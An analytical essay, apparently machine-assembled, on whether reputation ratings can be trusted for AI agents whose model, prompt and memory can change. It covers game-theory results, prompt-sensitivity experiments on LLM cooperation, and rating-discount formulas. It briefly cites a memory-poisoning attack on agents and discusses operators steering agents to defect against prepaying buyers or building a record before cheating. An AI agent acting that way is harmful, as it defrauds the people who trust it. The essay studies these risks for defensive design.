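# Reputation for AI agents that can be reconfigured for each deployment

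## What does a reputation system assume about the party it rates?

A reputation system collects reports on how a party behaved in past dealings and shows them to anyone considering dealing with that party. The familiar ones rate people and firms. The auction site eBay, for example, asks the buyer and seller whether they were satisfied, raises or lowers each one's score by a point based on the other's answer, and publishes the ratings from the past twelve months. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, judged this method very crude but apparently good enough. Several groups now want to build something similar for AI agents, which people have begun to let book travel, negotiate and buy on their behalf. An AI agent is a language model together with the prompt, memory, tools and software through which it acts. Unlike an eBay seller, an agent can change almost entirely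 between deals while keeping its name.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a customer database cleaned. It finds a selling agent it has never dealt with, which offers a good price, wants the money in advance, and has 500 good ratings and no bad ones. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to pay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists the properties of a task that bear on a decision like this. Two that matter a lot here are how easily the buyer can check the result and whether anyone can undo the damage if it turns out badly. If the buyer could test the cleaned data in a minute, or get its money back on demand, it could more or less ignore the ratings. It can do neither, so it has to rely mostly on the ratings.

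### Informing and disciplining

Those ratings could help the buyer in two ways. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a reputation mechanism as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. As information, the ratings let the buyer estimate what sort of seller it faces. As a sanction, they give the seller something to lose. An Uber driver whose score falls below the platform's threshold can lose access to the platform, and drivers know this while they are driving.

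Reviews inform customers about a business and give its owner a reason to do good work. These two functions usually occur together in ordinary markets, but either can exist without the other. In a restaurant's last week before closing, its reviews still describe the cooking accurately, but the owner no longer has much reason to fear a bad one. The owner of a restaurant that opened yesterday already has good reason to cook well, even though there are no reviews for customers to learn from. Reconfigurable agents separate the two functions in a similar way.

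### Learning a hidden type

In game theory, a player's type is the hidden characteristic that determines how it tends to act. An identity's record is the stored history of its past conduct, which a buyer uses to guess the type.

Take the simplest version. A seller is either reliable, in which case it always cooperates (delivers what it promised), or an opportunist, which cooperates half the time, at random. The buyer starts out thinking the two equally likely, so its prior probability for the reliable type is 0.5. It then sees the seller cooperate $n$ times in a row. A reliable seller produces that run with probability 1, an opportunist with probability $0.5^n$. Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened, gives

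$$P(\text{reliable} \mid n \text{ cooperative acts}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5^n} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5^n}$$

The probability that the seller is reliable is about 0.67 after one cooperative act, 0.97 after five, and 1/(1 + 0.5^10), or about 0.999, after ten. Even a buyer who started at 0.01 would reach about 0.91 after ten. A single failure to deliver reduces the probability to zero, because a reliable seller in this model never fails.

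After 500 good ratings, the same formula puts the probability that the party is an opportunist at roughly $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Nobody should believe that number, because when a model yields odds like these, nearly all of the real doubt concerns the model itself. Some of that doubt is familiar from human markets, where ratings inflate. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite research in which nearly all Airbnb listings cluster between 4.5 and 5 stars. But the formula also assumes that a single type produced all 500 acts and will produce the next one, an assumption that is rarely strained in human markets. Standard reputation software builds this in. The Beta Reputation System, a widely used method that does a similar Bayesian calculation, assumes that a party's behaviour follows a probability distribution that never changes.

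### Making misconduct cost future business

The opportunist in the example flips a coin, but a real seller might cheat or deliver depending on which is more profitable. Reputation's second job is to influence that choice. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a firm can profit from acting tough towards early challengers, because later ones will infer how it might treat them. This can work even if the firm isn't tough by nature, as long as challengers think it might be.

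Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general version. One long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once and see everything that happened before. Ask which fixed strategy the long-lived player would most like to commit itself to, if it could (the "Stackelberg strategy"). For a seller this might be "always do honest work". Now suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the seller being a committed type that always plays this way. Then a sufficiently patient seller gets close to the payoff of real commitment in every Nash equilibrium (every combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own). Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the lower bound in this form:

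$$v \;\geq\; \delta^{\kappa}\,u^{*} + (1-\delta^{\kappa})\,u_{\min}$$

Here $v$ is the seller's average payoff per period, with later periods discounted. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the seller values the next period relative to this one. $u^{*}$ is the payoff from the Stackelberg strategy when opponents expect it, and $u_{\min}$ is the seller's lowest possible payoff in a period while playing that strategy. $\kappa$ is the largest number of periods in which opponents can fail to respond as if they expected honest work.

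$\kappa$ is finite because the buyers' belief in the committed type can't rise above 1. Each time the seller does honest work, buyers raise this belief by dividing it by the probability they had given to honest work. In the earlier example, the buyer first expected cooperation with probability 0.75, so the belief rose from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If the belief starts at $\mu$, buyers can give honest work a probability of $\pi$ or less in at most $\ln\mu/\ln\pi$ periods.

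Suppose, for illustration, that buyers place a large order only if they expect honest work with probability above 0.8, and otherwise place a small one. Honest work earns the seller 1 on a large order and 0 on a small one, and buyers initially assign a 1 percent probability to the seller being the committed type. Then $\kappa$ is 20. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 is guaranteed at least $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, per period, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the guarantee is only about 0.12. The discipline therefore depends heavily on the seller expecting to stay in business under the same name for a long time.

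This form of the theorem applies to games where both sides move at once, and Levine and Fudenberg note that the result has to change when they don't. This matters for the purchasing agent because, with prepayment, the buyer moves first. If the buyer declines to pay, it never finds out what the seller would have done, and a seller that nobody buys from can't build a record of honesty.

A second strand of theory, from evolutionary biology, asks how widely a record has to circulate. In the model of Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, players meet at random and practically never meet the same partner twice. One can help the other at a cost $c$ to itself, which gives the other a benefit $b$, larger than $c$. Helping raises the helper's public score and refusing lowers it. Cooperation through reputation then requires

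$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

where $q$ is the probability that a player knows the score of the partner in front of it. A rough way to see this: a player who stops helping saves $c$ each time, but loses $b$ whenever a potential helper knows its score, which happens with probability $q$. Refusing stops paying once $qb$ exceeds $c$. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, more than a quarter of partners have to know the score. Nowak and Sigmund present this as a necessary condition. It doesn't guarantee cooperation, and when they let strategies mutate, their simulated populations went through endless cycles of cooperation and defection.

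People seem to respond to reputational pressure. In the experiments that Nowak and Sigmund reviewed in 2005, many players became more than twice as willing to give money to a stranger once they knew others would hear about it.

The evidence for language models is weaker. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six agents, running on models from 2024 and 2025, play four social dilemmas (games in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates). On a payoff scale where 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation, the agents averaged 0.07 without any mechanism to encourage cooperation. When they changed partners every round but could see each partner's last three rounds, the average rose to 0.32, but it rose only to 0.23 when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Repeated play against the same partner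 gave 0.59, and enforceable contracts gave 0.80. The paper proves that records could sustain full cooperation at these settings, so the shortfall came from how the agents played. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet.

I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, since each pairing ran only three times and newer models may play differently. The agents in these games also had to respond to reputation on their own. In a market, someone usually reads the agent's ratings, cares about the revenue, and can rewrite the agent in response. Reputation may discipline that person even if it barely affects the model.

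### What sits behind an agent's name

So who is behind the agent, and what can they change? *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, contains a compact formal description. At each step $t$ the agent's action $a_t$ is a random draw:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. $\mathcal{I}$ is the standing instruction, $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, and $m_t$ is what the software has just retrieved from memory. In the seller example, the chance of cooperating was constant, at either 1 or 0.5. For an agent, it is a function of all these inputs, and different people control different inputs. If an agent has a type at all, that type belongs to the whole combination. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents in product development, likewise defines an agentic application as a configured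 deployment that combines a specific model, system prompt and set of tool connections.

Hu and colleagues use a longer list of six parts, taken from Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Three parties influence these parts. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, the operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent, and the user is whoever gives it work.

| Part | What it is | Who controls it |
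|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained language model itself | The developer trains and updates it; the operator picks which model to run |
| Orchestration | The code that divides up the work, calls the model and passes results along | The operator |
| Memory | Stored notes and documents that the software retrieves when they seem relevant | The operator can edit or wipe it; users and outsiders can add to it |
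| Prompt | The standing instructions, or system prompt | The operator |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent, such as making payments or sending email | The operator |
| Runtime context | The text the model is working from at that moment | The user, the counterparty, and any website or tool whose output the agent reads |

The operator controls most of the items in the table, which is one reason so many proposals focus on operators. But a developer can update a hosted model without telling the operators who rely on it. Outsiders can also tamper with an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2 percent success, using only ordinary queries. And a single name can cover several models when one agent hands parts of the job to others that the buyer never sees.

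### Which assumptions give way

The selling agent described earlier has 500 good ratings. On Monday its operator switches it to a cheaper model and adds a line to the system prompt about keeping costs down, but its name and ratings stay the same. On Tuesday the purchasing agent calculates from those ratings that the seller is almost certainly reliable. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratings are for the configuration (the particular model version, system prompt, memory, tools and orchestration software) that ran until Sunday, and the purchasing agent is about to pay a different one.

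A reputation system assumes that a name still refers to the same entity and that the entity's conduct stays stable, or drifts only within limits. These assumptions don't always fail together. An operator who fixes a spelling mistake in the prompt has changed the configuration, but the agent will probably behave just as before. Conversely, an agent's conduct can shift without any change to its settings, because its memory has filled up or a counterparty has written something persuasive into its context. Only the second assumption matters for prediction. But a buyer can't observe stability directly, so it relies on whether the entity is the same, which works tolerably well for people.

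Monday's swap does less damage to reputation as a way of disciplining the operator. The operator still owns the name, earns money from it, and will lose business if the cheaper model does poor work, so a patient operator has much the same reason to be careful as it had on Sunday. But if the developer's update caused the decline, bad ratings would penalize an operator who didn't choose the update, and might deter nothing until the operator noticed and switched models.

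Reputation disciplines a party only if that party can't easily escape a bad record. In the Levine and Fudenberg model, the long-lived player has one history and can't get away from it, so cheating today reduces what it earns later. If an operator can drop a ruined name and register another for next to nothing (whitewashing), cheating reduces its future earnings only by the amount the old name earned beyond what a new one would. The operator can do this without changing the configuration, so the same model, prompt and tools reappear with no history. Buyers also learn less, because the bad records they would have learned from are no longer attached to anyone who is trading.

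Hu and colleagues go further and say that language-model agents satisfy none of the preconditions of reputation. If that claim is too strong, the obvious response is to attach an agent's record to something harder to change than its name. There are three main candidates.

The first is the operator, the firm that runs the selling agent. The 500 ratings would then belong to the firm, along with the ratings of every other agent it runs. They would still apply to the same firm after Monday's swap, and the firm has money and future business to lose. But a firm can run both good and bad agents, so a buyer who knows only the firm's average rating may not know much about the agent it is dealing with.

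The second option is to attach ratings to the configuration, meaning the exact model, prompt, tools and other settings that earned them. Tuesday's buyer would then see a seller with no history. This option is the best for informing buyers, but it discards evidence whenever the operator makes a small improvement. It also makes it unclear whom the ratings would discipline, since a configuration owns nothing and loses nothing when buyers stay away.

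The third is a verified identity, an identifier that a registry or cryptographic check, rather than the agent's own claim, links to something such as a registered company or a particular piece of software. How much this helps depends on what the check covers. If it covers only the legal owner, the purchasing agent can identify whom to sue but not which model it paid.

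## How far can an operator change how cooperative an agent is?

On Monday the selling agent's operator changed both the model and a line of the prompt. Several experiments vary one of these at a time and count how often the agent cooperates, mostly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. In an early study, published in 2025, Phelps and Russell asked whether GPT models would play the game altruistically, cooperatively, competitively or selfishly when prompted to. Newer experiments cover more models, and in some of them the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect.

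### Telling an agent to be cooperative or selfish

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games with five commercial models, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Each game lasted ten rounds, which the players knew from the start. Each player's prompt described its character in one line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and no player learned which line its partner had. The prompts came in five languages. The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which shouldn't affect an ideally rational player because it only changes the units. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played the same 2,000 games as each of the others, but the paper reports it separately because its developer had labelled it a preview.

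The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated, at the original payoffs and at a tenth of them. Half of the players got each line, so these rates can be calculated from the averages and differences that Han and colleagues report. Each rate is based on 2,000 decisions.

| Model | Original payoffs, "cooperative" | Original payoffs, "selfish" | One tenth, "cooperative" | One tenth, "selfish" |
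|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 | 36 | 26 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55 | 60 | 49 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 89 | 65 | 41 | 98 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 77 | 3 | 96 |
| Grok 4.20 | 65 | 97 | 23 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 | 29 | 95 | 35 |

At the original payoffs, agents with the same "cooperative" line cooperated between 7 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. Changing only the line changed the cooperation rate by 70 percentage points for Qwen and 69 for Gemini 3.1, but only 5 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

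Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, at all ten payoff factors. All five main models did the same at the two smallest factors, where no number in the prompt was larger than 1. Claude and Gemini 3.5 switched to the expected direction at the larger factors. Claude, for example, cooperated 22 points less under the "cooperative" line at the two smallest factors and 21 points more at the other eight, with 95 percent confidence intervals of at most 4 points either side. Only Gemini 3.1 responded as an operator would expect throughout.

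The prompt is confusing, so these results don't show that selfish agents make better partners. It casts the players as suspects under interrogation, who choose between "Option A" and "Option B" and should minimise their penalties. At the original payoffs, two suspects who both choose B get a penalty of 2 each, and two who both choose A get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. So B is the cooperative choice in the game theorist's sense. But a suspect told "You are cooperative" might reasonably cooperate with the police by choosing A. Han and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the reversal in Qwen and Grok, though they don't claim to have shown it.

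A model could also mistake the penalties for rewards and try to get as many points as it can. Both players would then get 6 each if they chose A and 2 each if they chose B, while a player who chose B against A would get 10 and the other 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but A is now the cooperative option and B the selfish one. A model that made this mistake and followed its instruction perfectly would produce the reversed pattern. The Chinese and Arabic prompts encourage the mistake because they list penalties and then tell the player to maximise its reward. Those two languages can't explain the whole effect, because Qwen's gap at one tenth of the payoffs averaged 92 points across all five languages. The researchers checked that their logs scored every move correctly, but this doesn't test whether the models understood the game.

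Under either misreading, the models followed the instruction as they understood it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an instruction to be selfish affects an agent's dealings in general. It is better evidence that one word can move some models most of the way between never cooperating and always cooperating, and that an operator can't tell without testing whether cooperation will rise or fall. This unpredictability hardly protects a buyer from a dishonest operator, who can test the instruction, see that it has the reverse effect, and use the opposite one. An honest operator who skips the test could make an agent less cooperative while trying to make it more so.

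The experiment also didn't test players without a character line, so we can't tell from it how any of these models behaves by default, or whether Qwen's 70-point gap came mainly from one line raising cooperation or from the other lowering it.

### Laying out the same instruction differently

Most operators won't write "You are selfish" into a prompt, but they will tidy their prompts up. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such edits in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their concern was social scientists' use of language models to simulate people, but the experiment applies equally well to agents.

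Researchers gave GPT-5.2 a character description saying that the agent is strategic and wants to maximise its payoff. They changed only the layout, using a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. The agents played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with ordinary rewards, with 30 runs per condition. When both agents had the same layout, pairs with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs with prose.

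In games against a scripted opponent that always cooperates, a player gets 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so two players' average scores can differ by at most 2 points per round. The agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than the agents with prose, so the table agents must have defected in essentially every round and the prose agents in essentially none. The list agents earned 1.46 points less per round than the table agents, which means they defected about 27 percent of the time.

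All of these agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, and the way to do that against an opponent who never retaliates is to defect. Plausibly, the layout changed how literally GPT-5.2 took its instruction. A buyer who pays in advance resembles the scripted cooperator, so the choice between prose and a table would determine whether that buyer always or never got the goods. An operator seems unlikely to think of telling customers about this edit.

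Ye and colleagues also varied how the agent saw the history of earlier rounds, as a table or a narrative and with or without summary statistics, but most of the resulting shifts in cooperation were under 10 points. Describing the two moves as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation, even though the payoffs were the same. The effect of layout depended heavily on the model. It was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

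These results come from one character description in one game, and the paper doesn't correct its significance tests for the number of comparisons. Correcting them would matter for some of the smaller effects, but not much for a 76-point gap.

### Models that barely respond

DeepSeek's 1-point shift suggests that some models have tendencies that persist when the prompt changes. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* provides more evidence. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies, including a trusting psychology student, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a man who retaliates if betrayed. They put each one in the system prompt of four small open models: Ministral 3B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each agent talked with a partner running on GPT-4.1 mini, and then both chose at the same time whether to split or steal. The payoffs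 were those of a prisoner's dilemma, with splitting as cooperation.

Across 160 sessions of 15 rounds, both sides split in about 74 percent of rounds. In fewer than 11 percent, one side stole while the other split. Ministral and Phi-4 split in every round of most of their sessions. The two Gemma models varied more, and Gemma 3 also changed its typical pattern of play when the researchers changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. An operator can adjust temperature without changing the prompt.

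When the biographies had an effect, it was mostly the expected one. Characters written as trusting or dutiful cooperated most, and self-interested ones exploited their partner more often. Leon and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which giving agents an agreeable personality led to cooperation in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. But they also cite 2025 work by Proverbio and colleagues in which "cooperative" and "selfish" personalities affected defection in ways that didn't always fit the predictions of game theory. So the reversals in the interrogation game were probably due in large part to that game's wording, and operators can often steer an agent the way they intend.

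It is unclear how much Ministral and Phi-4 resisted prompting. Across all the sessions, the rarest outcome was the partner stealing from an agent that split, so agents that always split may seldom have faced a theft. An agent that would have retaliated against theft, or punished it for the rest of the session, looks exactly like an unconditional cooperator if nobody steals from it. A buyer faces the same ambiguity when reading the record of a seller that has only had easy customers. Each combination of biography, model and temperature also had only one session. The group that exploited its partner most, the "analytical" characters, had just two members, and one character who "trains to win" ended up in the dutiful group. Ministral often revealed its decision during the conversation, which may have influenced the partner's choice. The sessions were in European Portuguese and used models much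 smaller than the ones companies usually deploy.

The interrogation game contains a different sign of stable tendencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same option in all ten rounds in only 9 percent of games, while Qwen and Grok did so in about 60 percent. These figures average over both character lines, all five languages and all ten payoff factors, so it's fair to call the gap a difference between the models. However, it concerns how consistently a model acts within one game, and Qwen's consistency didn't help predict which option it would stick to unless one also knew its instruction.

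On balance, models do have default tendencies, but the strength of these tendencies varies a lot between models. A model that cooperates under every prompt would make a seller's record much more informative. But an operator who wanted to run an honest-looking agent for a year and then cheat would have good reason to choose a model that follows its prompt closely.

### Changes the operator didn't make

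An agent may change even if its operator leaves the prompt alone. The operator's software calls a hosted model by name, and if that name has no date, the provider can point it to a new build at any time. An operator can reduce this risk by calling a dated version where the provider offers one. Han and colleagues note that two of their six models, both Gemini models, had undated names. The other four had dates in their names.

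The data include no observed case of a provider silently switching the model behind one name, but they do allow a comparison between two versions in the same product line, which gives some idea of what a switch could do. Suppose an agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the line "You are cooperative", and the provider replaces the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At the original payoffs, cooperation falls from 98 to 89 percent, which customers might not notice. At a tenth of the payoffs, it falls from 95 to 41 percent. The operator has changed nothing, but its instruction to be cooperative now reduces cooperation instead of increasing it. Google gave these two models different names, so this isn't a measurement of a silent update, which might well have a smaller effect.

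Such a change would be easy to detect with repeated tests. When the researchers repeated their Gemini 3.5 games at four payoff factors, cooperation differed from the first run by 0.2 to 3.8 points. An operator could rerun a fixed set of test games every week and investigate if cooperation shifted by 20 points. A customer usually can't do this because it sees only its own deals.

The size of the payoffs can also change how often an agent cooperates. Grok cooperated in 27 percent of decisions when the payoffs were a hundredth of their original size, 91 percent when they were doubled and 65 percent when they were multiplied by 100. Claude stayed between 37 and 45 percent over the whole range. The size of the numbers seems to matter more than how they are written. In a small check with Gemini 3.5, adding a decimal place changed the cooperation rate by about 1 percentage point, while raising the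 payoffs from a tenth of their original size to the full amount changed it by about 10.

The prompt's language also affected cooperation. At the original payoffs, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French and 50 percent in Vietnamese, although all three prompts gave the same correct instruction to minimise penalties. Each figure comes from only 40 games, but the differences are large. An English-speaking customer's good experiences with an agent might be a poor guide for a French-speaking customer, even on the same day and with the same configuration.

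### Predicting one prompt from another

Han and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a record made under one prompt predicts the same model's behavior under another. They divided the variation in cooperation among their five main models by source. Differences between models accounted for 45 percent. Another 17 percent came from models responding differently to language, and 18 percent from models responding differently to payoff size. Language by itself explained less than 2 percent, and payoff size about 6 percent. But they first averaged over the "cooperative" and "selfish" lines, the part of the prompt most like an operator's instruction, so these figures don't include its effect.

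The twelve cooperation rates at the original payoffs in the table above, from six models with two prompt lines each, allow a rough split of the variance that includes the interaction between model and line. About 31 percent of the variance lies between the models' averages. Almost none comes from the average difference between the two lines, because the models that reverse the usual response cancel out those that show it. The remaining 69 percent, approximately, comes from how each model reacts to the line. Without Gemini 3.1, the three figures become 43, 7 and 50 percent. Most of the variation among these agents, or at least half of it, therefore depends on the combination of model and prompt, so asking which of the two matters more is slightly the wrong question.

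A buyer would care more directly about the correlation between a model's cooperation under one line and its cooperation under the other. This is about −0.4 across the six models and about −0.1 without Gemini 3.1. The sample is far too small to distinguish either number from zero. But a record is useful for prediction only if this correlation is clearly positive, and neither estimate is positive.

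This is close to a worst case, since the two lines are opposites and the game confused at least some of the models. Adding a sentence about keeping costs down is a milder change. But changing a paragraph into a list seems even milder, and it moved two of the four models that Ye and colleagues tested by more than 75 points.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the variance due to the model from the variance due to the prompt. One that did would run every model in a large set with every prompt in a large set. Write the long-run cooperation rate of model $m$ under prompt $p$ as

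$$Y_{mp} = \mu + M_m + P_p + I_{mp}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how much more cooperative the model is than average, $P_p$ is the same for the prompt, and $I_{mp}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. If $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are the variances of the last three terms, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

is the correlation to expect between the same model's rates under two prompts drawn at random. With $\rho$ near 1, a buyer who knew the model could mostly ignore changes to the prompt. With $\rho$ near 0, a record from before the change would say next to nothing about conduct after it.

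The prompts should come from agents that companies run, along with the edits their operators made. It would make sense to estimate $\rho$ separately for small edits and complete rewrites, because a buyer might reasonably trust an agent's record after a small edit but not after a rewrite. The experiment also needs a condition with no character description, to measure how each model behaves by default, and a test of whether each model understands the payoffs. It should probably replace the prisoner's dilemma with a game closer to a sale, in which one side pays first and the other decides whether to deliver.

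Such an experiment with 20 models, 30 prompts and 40 games for each combination would take 24,000 games and measure each cooperation rate with a standard error of at most about 8 percentage points. Han and colleagues ran 12,000 games for less than 160 dollars, including pilots and failed runs, so at similar prices per game it would cost a few hundred dollars. Larger models and longer, more realistic tasks would cost more. Repeating the games every month would also measure how much hosted models change while keeping the same name.

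## How much does a record predict when the agent behind a name can change?

In the opening example, 500 good ratings left the buyer with a doubt of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, because the calculation assumed that one unchanging seller had earned them all and would do the next job too. To relax that assumption, suppose that before each deal the operator replaces the configuration with probability $L$, without telling anyone. The new configuration is drawn at random from the population the buyer assumed at the start, which is half reliable and half opportunist. The buyer knows $L$ but can't see the replacements.

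### A ceiling on trust

Let $p_t$ be the buyer's probability, just before deal $t$, that the seller is the reliable type. The seller then delivers. As in the earlier example, where an opportunist delivers half the time, this raises the belief to

$$\frac{p_t}{p_t + 0.5(1-p_t)} = \frac{2p_t}{1+p_t}$$

But the operator may replace the configuration before the next deal. With probability $1-L$ the seller's type is what it was, and with probability $L$ it is a new draw, which is reliable half the time. The belief going into the next deal is therefore

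$$p_{t+1} = (1-L)\,\frac{2p_t}{1+p_t} + \frac{L}{2}$$

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the theory, use an update of the same form.

With $L = 0.1$, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after one delivery, 0.88 after five and 0.905 after ten. The next 490 deliveries add less than 0.001. At a belief of 0.905, a delivery raises it by 0.045, and the possibility that the operator has since changed the agent lowers it by the same amount. To find this point for any $L$, set $p_{t+1} = p_t = p^*$ and multiply through by $1 + p^*$, which gives

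$$p^{*2} - \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}L\right)p^* - \tfrac{1}{2}L = 0$$

The positive solution is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tfrac{3}{2}L + \sqrt{\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}L\right)^2 + 2L}\,\right]$$

An unbroken run of deliveries brings the belief ever closer to $p^*$ but never past it, because the belief starts below $p^*$ and a higher belief before a deal always leads to a higher one after it. This ceiling is 0.990 for $L = 0.01$, about 0.905 for $L = 0.1$ and 0.75 for $L = 0.3$, and it is roughly $1 - L$ when $L$ is small. About half of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that the operator has just installed an opportunist, and the other half from the chance that it installed one earlier that has delivered by luck ever since.

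Since opportunists deliver half the time, a ceiling of 0.905 means at least 4.7 percent of prepaid orders will go wrong, however good the record is. At $L = 0.3$, that minimum rises to 12.5 percent. The ceiling also depends on how reliable a typical replacement is. If 90 percent of the population were reliable, the ceiling would be 0.98 at $L = 0.1$.

Failures also matter less. In the original example, one failure permanently reduced the belief to zero. Now the belief falls to $L/2$, or 0.05, because the operator may have replaced the agent that failed. Nine deliveries in a row then bring it back to about 0.89.

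### Discounting old ratings

The configuration that earned a rating $k$ deals ago is still running with probability $(1-L)^k$, since it must have survived $k$ chances of replacement. This is also the correlation between the seller's type then and its type now, so it is a natural weight to give the rating. A rating loses half its weight in about 69 deals at $L = 0.01$, 6.6 at $L = 0.1$, and two at $L = 0.3$. The weights of an endless record add up to $(1-L)/L$, which is nine at $L = 0.1$, so on average only nine of the seller's 500 ratings were earned by the configuration that is about to do the work.

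A system that keeps running totals of good and bad ratings can apply these weights by multiplying both totals by $1-L$ before it adds each new rating. Hu and colleagues point out that TRAVOS, an established trust model for software agents, instead gives every past interaction the same weight, which amounts to assuming that $L$ is zero. eBay publishes twelve months of ratings, which is a cruder discount because a rating counts fully for a year and then not at all.

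Operators presumably update agents as time passes, not after a fixed number of deals, so it makes more sense to discount ratings by age. If an operator replaces the configuration once a month on average, at random times, a rating that is $d$ days old should have a weight of $e^{-d/30}$. Five hundred ratings spread evenly over a year would then count as about 41, but a busy agent could collect 500 ratings in the past week, and those would count as about 446.

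The example also treats every change as a completely fresh draw, which is too pessimistic about small edits. Say the operator changes something with probability $c$ before each deal, and the agent's types before and after a change have correlation $\rho$, the quantity that the experiment proposed earlier would measure. The effect is the same as a fresh draw with probability

$$L = c(1-\rho)$$

If an operator edits the prompt before one deal in five, $L$ is 0.1 when $\rho$ is 0.5, but only 0.02 when $\rho$ is 0.9. Nobody dealing with an agent currently has good values for $c$ or $\rho$. An operator could fairly easily publish $c$ as a change log, though customers would have to believe it.

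### Why occasional change can strengthen incentives

A buyer who wants to predict the next deal always prefers a lower $L$. But in several economic models, the operator has more reason to behave well when buyers put less faith in its record, at least when change is rare.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that a reputation can disappear even when the agent behind it never changes. It studies a long-lived player with a fixed type. The player is either committed to one way of acting, such as honest work, or free to act in its own interest. Its short-lived partners see only a noisy public signal of what it did. Any signal can follow any action, but over many deals the frequencies would reveal a fixed way of acting. The model also assumes that a free player wouldn't choose the committed type's conduct in equilibrium if the game were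 played only once. Under these assumptions, the partners of a free player almost surely learn eventually that it is free, and its reputation for commitment disappears.

This happens because a long record makes customers almost certain that a seller is honest. They then put one bad result down to bad luck, so the seller can cut a corner with almost no harm to its reputation. It does this repeatedly, and customers can eventually tell from the accumulated results. If they saw every action perfectly, a single lapse would expose the seller, and the reputation could last. Much of what agents do can't be observed that well. A few wrong addresses in a cleaned database, for example, might come from carelessness or from a difficult file. The loss of reputation is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which concerns the seller's average payoff counted from its first deal, when it still has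 to convince every customer. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the seller's type.

Bengt Holmström described a similar effect for managers in 1982. In his model of career concerns, neither the manager nor the employers know how talented the manager is. Employers pay according to their current estimate, and good results raise that estimate whether talent or effort produced them. The manager therefore works harder than the immediate reward justifies. *Reputation in Markets* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes the manager as trying both to look like able managers and to avoid looking like less able ones. The extra effort fades as employers become sure of their estimate, but it can last if talent keeps changing, because employers then always have more to learn.

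*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) applies this idea to firms. A competent firm can choose high or low effort, while an inept one can only exert low effort. Customers receive noisy signals of quality and pay what they expect the product to be worth. Now and then a firm leaves, and a newcomer of either type inherits its reputation without customers noticing. In the model, customers respond only to their current belief about the firm, so they can't agree to boycott it for a while after a bad result. In the simplified version presented in the 2013 survey, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always exerts high effort, provided the cost of effort is low enough. Without replacements, in the simplest symmetric case, the competent firm always exerts low effort in the only equilibrium where firms don't randomise.

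A numerical example shows how the two effects diverge. Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the customer. A competent seller that makes an effort gets good results 90 percent of the time, an inept seller gets them 60 percent of the time, and half of all replacements are competent. The table describes a seller with the best possible record, assuming that competent sellers make the effort. The last column shows how much more the seller can charge next time after a good result than after a bad one.

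| Chance of replacement per deal ($L$) | Highest belief that the seller is competent | Price lost through one bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
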